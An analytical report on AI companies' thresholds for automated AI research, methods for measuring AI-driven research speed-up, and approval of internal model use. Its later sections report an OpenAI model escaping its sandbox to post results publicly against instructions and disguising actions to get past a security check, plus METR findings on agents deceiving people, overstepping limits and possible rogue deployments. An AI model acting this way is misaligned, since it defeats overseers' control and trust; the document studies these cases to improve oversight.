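- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
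- find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounty programme
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

The industry list is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require about level 4 security on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. However, Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if its competitors do not. Version 3.0 also ended Anthropic's earlier promise to hold back until its safeguards were adequate, whatever competitors did.

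Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and it finished the jailbreak work in October. In August, thezvi judged that the company was not close to completing its list, and that completing it would not be enough.

California may not be able to enforce these plans. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, the state probably could not fine Anthropic for reaching the threshold without the safeguards.

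### Levels at other companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security.

OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research. A model can reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. These definitions predate the rewrite of its safety rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, so anyone applying them should check for a newer version.

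The gap between the two levels is wide. A company whose progress had tripled could still be below Critical, and the High level adds security against theft but no specific duty to show that the models are aligned.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind recommends roughly RAND security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. It also calls for a safety case before external release and for large-scale internal use.

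Neither Meta's framework of February 2025 nor xAI's framework of August 2025 had a threshold for automated research. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered misuse and loss of control.

### A system that speeds up progress 1.6 times

Suppose the company from the weekend example builds a better system. It runs for a week without direction, and with its help the company's models improve 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI. Researchers still choose the questions. The table shows how each company's wording would apply to this system if that company had built it.

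| Threshold | Main safeguards | Does the system reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, checkpoint | ASL-3 security nearly ready; more tests | Probably |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security; case on misaligned goals | Undecided: a week of research may not cover an entry-level researcher's whole job |
| Anthropic 2025, AI R&D-5 | Security against states; probably a case on misaligned goals | No, unless progress without AI is already at least 1.25 times the 2018–2024 average |
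| Anthropic July 2026, automated research | The five plans above | Not on current progress; yes if Anthropic expects AI to double the pace |
| OpenAI 2025, High | High security standard | Undecided, but likely |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical | Halt development until safeguards are specified | Not on speed, which would have to be five times that of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | RAND level 3 security; safety case | Undecided: "substantially" has no number |
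| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | RAND level 4 security; safety case | Probably not, because people still choose the questions |

The week-long run settles almost none of these cases. Its length does not even prove that the system passes Anthropic's old checkpoint, because a slow system might need a week for a job that an expert finishes in an afternoon.

The baseline matters much more. Suppose the company has also bought more processors and would progress at 1.25 times the 2018–2024 average without AI. With the system's help, its total pace is 1.25 × 1.6, or twice that average. This reaches AI R&D-5 because Anthropic's 2025 definition counted all growth in effective compute, but it doesn't reach the July 2026 threshold, because the processors are part of the pace without AI and the system's own contribution is only 1.6. The same facts could therefore require security against state attackers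 under the 2025 version of the policy and nothing new under the July 2026 version.

Under the July wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold through progress that it "observes or expects". If its managers forecast that the next system will raise the factor from 1.6 to 2, they should treat the threshold as met now. This gives them time to prepare, but an outsider cannot check a forecast as easily as a test score. It also means that Anthropic may meet the threshold when a particular model does not. Zinner notes that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, one day after it published a system card in which it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not.

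### Are the thresholds vague, late and rewritten?

The critics make a good case that the thresholds are vague, since words such as "substantially" and "plausible" leave the hardest decisions to the company. They are also right that the company keeps changing the rules. thezvi writes that he no longer takes these documents literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. The original idea was to agree on the response before a company had a valuable model waiting and a reason to rationalise.

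The timing of the changes supports him. Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it could no longer rule the level out with much confidence. It raised the bar for acceleration a week before the date that its August Risk Report covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

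Anthropic defends itself by arguing that the early definitions tracked the wrong thing. It argued in 2024 that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires. It also says the current threshold, which aims to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

One explanation is that the developers learned what they were trying to measure by trying to measure it, and this is fairly convincing for the April and July changes. Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster progress, and if AI only keeps progress from slowing, that is not a runaway process. Anthropic also declared in November that it had met its threshold, which a company determined to keep changing the threshold would be unlikely to do.

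But this defence does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the lower level. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Growing doubt about AI R&D-4 was therefore a reason to apply the safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, a model reaches the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so Anthropic can now carry on when it is in doubt. Anthropic softened the effect by publishing a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the case required by AI R&D-4 would have covered. Still, the change in the burden of proof seems more important than the change in any number. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February Risk Report, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

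thezvi accepts that if companies could never relax a rule, they would never write a strict one, so a ban on changes would not solve the problem. A company could instead apply a looser definition only to models it has not started to train. It could then correct a mistake, but could not loosen the definition to clear a model it already has.

### Capability, acceleration or access

Much of the disagreement comes from what the thresholds measure. A capability threshold such as AI R&D-4 depends on what a model can do, so a company can test for it before the model has changed anything. This makes it the best trigger for safeguards that take months to build. However, the tests become less useful as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in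 capability. New tests can help for a while. To assess whether a model could fully replace its research staff, Anthropic uses a benchmark of problems its teams had already solved, and treats a score of about 85% as the relevant level. But diagnosing these problems is easier than knowing which new ones are worth working on.

An acceleration threshold measures the danger more directly, because very fast progress would leave people without time to respond. It also applies whatever causes the speed-up, even if no single model looks impressive. But the evidence comes late, and someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI. Even the overall pace is uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence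 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the estimate cannot establish whether the company has crossed it.

A threshold can also depend on how much autonomy and access a company gives a system. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included such a threshold since version 3.0, separate from its threshold for automated research. It applies to systems that the company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of acting independently and covertly. Anthropic recommends that developers with such systems argue that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself commits to describing the systems, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports.

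Whether the 1.6-times system reaches this threshold depends on its permissions. It probably does if it can edit the code that trains the next model, and probably does not if it works in a sealed environment and people check everything it produces. "Extensive" and "moderate" are vague too, but here the company could easily be more precise, for example by requiring a review before any system runs for more than a day with write access to training code. Staff could check this by reading the permissions, without estimating anything.

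An access threshold would not catch every danger, because a sealed system could still suggest an algorithm that doubles the pace of progress once people adopt it. A developer therefore needs more than one kind of threshold, and should use access to decide what review a run needs and capability tests to decide when to start building stronger security. Measured acceleration is better as a check on both, because if progress speeds up while every capability test still shows a safe margin, the tests are probably missing something.

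## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Any figure for how much AI speeds up a company's AI research depends on an estimate of how fast its models would have improved if its staff had worked without AI. The company can measure only how fast they actually improved. Developers and outside researchers have tried to estimate the speedup by testing what models can do, counting the code they write, asking staff how much faster they work, and tracking models' scores over time. In 2026 these methods produced figures for Anthropic ranging from 1.1 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

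### Task tests and time horizons

The simplest approach is to give a model research tasks and count how many it completes. This stops working once models complete nearly all of them, because a rise from 95% to 97% could reflect a small improvement or a very large one. Anthropic's tests had begun to saturate in this way by August, which made the company less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga (2026).

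A test with no maximum score can keep measuring progress as models improve. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's research did not speed up by the same factor. Its engineers have probably already optimised the code they use in their own work, which leaves less for a model to gain, and speeding up code is only one of many tasks in AI research.

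METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. On the original task set, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

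This measure becomes imprecise when a model can complete almost all of the tasks in the set. If hardly any of those tasks take a person more than a day, the model's horizon might be two days or two months. Long tasks are also slow to add, because someone has to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. Otherwise, METR has to estimate the time.

On 20 November, METR published a new version of its task set, with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models and reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did badly on new research tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical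 arguments.

One likely reason is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use for teaching a model to choose a research direction, because success may take months to confirm. A model's horizon can therefore grow quickly while its research judgement improves slowly. But Anthropic's strongest models were not public, so METR's update cannot show whether they would have failed too.

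Time horizons also seem to overstate how long agents can work on ordinary tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for their own staff's requests. He finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of at most about tenfold, because experts often finish tasks much faster than the generally skilled programmers it uses for comparison.

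Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a benchmark horizon of several hours can work reliably for that long without supervision. It is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, because an agent that fails half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can spot the failures quickly. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even while the agents became more useful.

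### Code, agents and staff surveys

Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, up from more than 80% in May, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). This measure will soon saturate because it can't go above 100%. It also counts code for a pointless experiment the same as code for a good one. The volume of code has no upper limit, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much as in earlier years. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality.

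OpenAI's November post has a more useful structure, separating the inputs to research, such as agents and computing power, from how researchers use them and from the resulting improvement in models. The inputs have grown very fast. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and just over $600 in mid-August. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

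Output has grown much more slowly than the time AI agents spend working. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents' working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. One measure of output is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is about 17%, and it may not be real, because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

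There are at least two explanations. The agents may be doing a lot of work that contributes little to better models, or the benefits may be delayed, because much of the agents' October work will only affect models that OpenAI finishes training months later. OpenAI would need to publish the same measures for about another year to show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's figures on how its researchers use agents suggest that hours saved and experiments per researcher could both overstate how much AI speeds up research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Researchers said they could now test experimental tools in a day instead of several. But they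 also found mistakes in work that looked finished, and some took a lot of effort to correct. A measure that counts the hours an agent saves without subtracting the hours people spend on checking and repair will therefore be too high. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

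Staff surveys give the largest figures. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's earlier survey for its February Risk Report, and noted that METR's own past research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

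The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses the same ambiguity in an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. In the strict sense, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. But an employee might only mean that the tasks she hands to Claude take a quarter of the time.

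OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. This is a better question because it is easier to picture a team without four of its ten members than to picture one's own work without AI. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output depended only on its headcount, the remaining 60% of staff would have to become about 1.7 times as productive to compensate. Still, people may answer hypothetical questions badly, and they may be reluctant to trade away colleagues.

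### Illustration: twelve times faster at half the job

Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of a researcher's time by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. Her total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast, then *p* is 0.5, *s* is 12 and the overall speedup is about 1.85. In a 40-hour week, half the work still takes 20 hours and the other half takes an hour and 40 minutes, so she finishes in under 22 hours.

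Even if AI did its half instantly, she would be at most twice as fast. The share of work that AI speeds up, *p*, therefore matters more than how much faster AI makes that share, *s*. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.55, her total speed-up passes 2, and if it rises to 0.9, she becomes 5.7 times as fast. An employee who answers "12" in a survey usually means *s* but may mean the total speed-up, and has not said which.

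When AI makes researchers faster, the company's overall progress speeds up by less. Models improve partly because companies train them on more processors, and AI assistance with research does not directly change that part. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers how much faster researchers must be if overall progress has doubled. Better software would then have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

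Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the world's leading models gained roughly 35-fold per year between 2018 and 2024, with computing power contributing a factor of 4.2 and software the remaining 8.4. Compressing two years of progress into one would require a gain of about 1,225-fold. If computing power still contributed only 4.2, software would have to contribute about 290, which would have taken 2.7 years at the old pace. Cotra reaches a similar figure, between 2.5 and 3.

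Researchers also need processors to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to finding better software, so if computing power stays the same, labour must grow by the square of the gain in software. A 2.7-fold gain would therefore take about 7 times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because a company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster.

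She notes that this fits the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported, but the fit depends on what the staff meant. If AI made all their work 12 times as fast, the same model implies that the company's overall pace is about 2.5 times what it was, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. If AI sped up only half their work by that much, their labour is 1.85 times as fast and the company's pace rises by only about a fifth. The survey is therefore compatible with either a doubling of progress or a much smaller change.

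### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the company's overall pace is METR's. A small team from METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its progress had accelerated and how much of this was due to AI. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it received:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
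- the history of gains in pretraining, reinforcement learning and the efficient use of data and processors
- headcount, and which staff had contributed which gains
- computing power used for training in each area
- staff surveys, code counts and spending on agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

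Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. It also gave METR regular meetings with two researchers who METR believes know the most about measuring how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The comparison included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. It produced the estimate of a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about as much progress on these benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

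Anthropic's published estimates had been rising towards that figure. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models.

METR combined the index with its other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores, while METR also allowed for the possibility that the scores are a poor guide to progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff did not all agree on how to read the evidence.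 The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer.

METR then looked at what caused the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training, which it is confident did not occur. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

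Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and does not yet make major contributions by itself, although METR saw some signs that it soon might. METR also looked for limits that could stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, processors and new algorithms, and found no significant ones. METR is not confident in this finding because its view changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

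### Doubts about the doubling

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, though most versions were close to 2. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

The philosopher Toby Ord also gets a figure of 1.4, using a different method that Rodriguez describes. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, and adds that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

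thezvi replies that the one-off jump was a reasonable explanation only while people could see just the public models, because the internal models that came later continued the faster trend. METR also saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, which Ord did not. These are strong replies, but three models over about four months are not many, and outsiders cannot check the compute figures. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is probably true, but it means that the strongest evidence is also the evidence that readers cannot examine.

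Catching up with rivals may also have helped Anthropic speed up, since copying known methods is easier than discovering new ones. This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models. METR considers this possible, but says rivals might instead have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute does not fully rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced by it.

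METR lists further reasons the estimate might be wrong. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. This matters for Anthropic's threshold, whose baseline is the fastest earlier pace, not an average. The estimate could also be too low, because the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world ability and some growth rates may have risen again recently.

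Based on public evidence, Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since October 2025 on tasks that are easy to check. The claim that AI is the main cause is plausible but relies heavily on METR's judgement. There is much less evidence that open-ended research has sped up by the same amount, and METR's failed evaluation-design task is a reason to doubt it. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

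### Illustration: AI's part of a 1.9-fold rise

With Anthropic's old pace set at 1 and its new pace at 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, so the old pace plus AI's contribution is 1.72.

The speedup can also be measured by comparing the company's current pace with its pace if it stopped using AI today. Without AI, it would keep the other 20% of the increase, or 0.18, so its pace would be 1.18. With AI, its pace is 1.9, which is about 1.61 times as fast. This figure is lower than 1.72 because the baseline includes advantages other than AI that the company lacked in 2025. It is also the closest match to what people usually mean by AI-driven acceleration.

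The table applies both calculations to several possible values for the overall pace, assuming each time that AI caused 80% of the increase.

| Overall pace, compared with the old pace | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Pace with AI, compared with the same company today without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 2.3 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

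A company that sets its threshold at a doubling could therefore reach it at an overall pace of 2.0, 2.25 or about 2.7, depending on the rule. All three values are within METR's range, so under any of the rules its estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the company has reached the threshold. The 80% share attributed to AI is also uncertain. At an overall pace of 2.3, the company passes the threshold under the middle column's rule, but if AI caused only 70% of the increase, the result falls to 1.91, which is below the threshold.

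Cotra reads Anthropic's July policy as requiring only an overall pace of 2.0 with AI as a plausible cause, and she concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A stricter reading requires AI by itself to double the pace, and METR's central estimate falls short of that. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's private data gave a figure of 1.97, so close to 2 that a small change in the benchmarks could have changed the answer even on Cotra's reading. Rodriguez adds that when Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed the threshold, it cited both its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

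### Records to keep

A developer cannot collect all of this evidence afterwards. By October, few researchers will remember how long a task took in March or whether the idea behind it came from a colleague or an agent. The company in the weekend example should therefore keep the following records from the start:

- for every model, including those it never releases, the date it finished training, the computing power it used and its scores on a fixed set of benchmarks
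- every month, the number of research staff and the amounts spent on experiments, data and agents
- for a random sample of tasks, an estimate of the human time needed, made before work begins, followed by the hours people really spent, including checking and repair
- for every improvement that goes into a model, the measured gain and who or what suggested the idea.

When the company introduces a harder benchmark, it should also run its older models on it. Otherwise it can't compare the new scores with the old trend.

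These records would show how the pace changed, but the company would still have to guess what its pace would have been without AI. To measure AI's effect, each month it could pick a small share of tasks at random, have staff do half of them without AI, and compare how long each half took. This would take some working time, and it would measure only the effect on individual tasks, since a company-wide trial would mean taking AI away from everyone for months. But the company could then measure *s* instead of relying on opinions, and it could estimate *p* from the same sample of tasks.

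The company should also choose and write down its attribution rule and baseline before it sees the results. If its threshold depends on expected progress, as Anthropic's does, the company should date and keep each forecast so that a reviewer can later compare it with the model the company actually built.

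## Approving and supervising use inside the company

When a company finishes training a new model, it must decide whether its own staff may use it. It can make this a formal decision, with a named approver and tests that the model must pass first, or it can let researchers switch to the newest model as soon as it runs. Internal use may then continue for a long time before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

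### The argument for a gate

Most of the case for requiring formal approval before internal use comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The report notes that the most capable systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where their most valuable use is AI research itself. A system covertly pursuing misaligned goals could poison training data or plant flaws in later models while its work looked normal. Testing at release would come too late to prevent this.

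Stix and colleagues also looked at how other industries handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides. Rules in these fields commonly call for risk evaluations and limit who inside an organisation may have access. They argue that an AI company can find out whether a system is too risky for internal use only by testing it beforehand or by waiting until something goes wrong.

Internal use also lacks some of the checks that a public product gets. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that when a released model misbehaves, users complain and the company often fixes the problem, but internal use produces no such signals. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public product's safety filters. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to assess both the risk that a model misbehaves on its own and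 the risk that an employee misuses or steals one.

Supporters of early access usually argue that staff can't find a model's faults without using it, because tests are shorter and more artificial than real work. They add that early access lets safety researchers start sooner, and that a company slows its own research by holding back its best model. These arguments are strong, but they only support starting with a small, monitored group of users. Stix and colleagues would allow that too, so the practical disagreement is about how much testing has to happen before the first user gets access.

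Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it allowed internal use of Mythos Preview, including checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A day's delay is short compared with six weeks of use. But no test run in a 24-hour review can last longer than a day, so the review could not have shown how the model behaves on the third day of a weekend project.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

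The best evidence for both sides comes from the long-horizon model that OpenAI took away from its staff and later gave back. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem, in a result OpenAI announced around May 2026. OpenAI gives two main examples of what went wrong.

One failure happened during an internal evaluation in which the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

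OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a training technique, but closing the submission would not have undone a leak of something more sensitive.

In another case, while working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. A security check blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It stated this openly in its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

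OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

- it turned the failures into new tests, and found that models which did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use
- it trained the model to remember instructions over long runs
- it added trajectory-level monitoring
- it gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

OpenAI replayed earlier episodes with these safeguards in place and judged the misaligned actions they missed to be of low severity. One of those actions, however, was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so the low harm was partly luck.

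OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

The account omits how many runs there were, how many went wrong, how long the pause lasted and who ordered it. It also omits how often the monitor missed actions or raised false alarms. Without the total number of runs, readers cannot work out the failure rate, and several weeks without a serious incident are weak evidence of safety if few people were using the model.

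thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, gives OpenAI credit for pausing a useful system and for publishing a candid account. However, he objects that OpenAI never explains why its earlier monitoring caught the problem only after the fact, and that the model still puts its goal ahead of its instructions. OpenAI's memory training was an attempt to change the model itself, so this is slightly unfair. But the published replay result is about how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not whether the model attempted fewer, so it does not answer him.

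The episode shows the value of early access, but it also supports requiring approval before a model is used more widely inside the company. OpenAI could pause access quickly only because few people had the model and someone was monitoring it.

### What an approval should contain

Stix and colleagues propose dividing the decision between a technical team and an independent board. The team would test the system, put the access limits in place and write a report. The board would read the report, decide whether staff may use the system, and set out who may use it and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts on the board, since employees have more to gain from approval, but concede that a company may still be able to overrule or disband such a board.

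Internal models change constantly through short-lived variants, so a board can't meet for every version. A workable rule from Delaney and colleagues is to require a new assessment when a system poses a higher risk than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or comes from a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A bug fix or one new tool would not by itself require an assessment. But small changes can add up, so Delaney and colleagues also recommend a report every three months.

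OpenAI now has a gate of this general kind. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it tightened its controls on training, evaluation and staff use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before the model becomes widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI monitors every run in which the model uses tools, and it paused work that did not meet the new rules. Its description of the gate does not specify a pass mark, who approves the model or how long the restricted period lasts.

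For the weekend example, a complete approval might look like this.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who approves? | A deployment team outside the researcher's own group; an independent board for each new generation of model |
| On what tests? | Tests for sabotage, sandbagging and staying within authorised scope, with at least one run as long as the longest that staff may start |
| For which users? | Twenty named researchers for the first month |
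| With which permissions? | Read the team's results, write to one folder and use a fixed amount of processor time, with no internet access and with credentials that expire on Monday morning |
| What withdraws it? | A serious action outside the authorised scope, a gap in monitoring, or a change that makes the model more capable or gives it more access |

The permissions are the easiest part to enforce, because software can refuse a command that exceeds them. Stix and colleagues suggest further limits, such as a cap on how much critical code a system may write without human review. For the most sensitive actions, they point to the controls on nuclear weapons, which require two people to act together.

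When new evidence undermines an earlier approval, Delaney and colleagues would give the company 14 days to submit an updated argument that the system is safe. That deadline is reasonable for a document but too long to leave the system running, and OpenAI was right to pause its model before rebuilding the safeguards.

### METR's findings at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them.

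METR assessed the risk of a rogue deployment by looking at the agents' means, motive and opportunity: what they could do, whether they might try it, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

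METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

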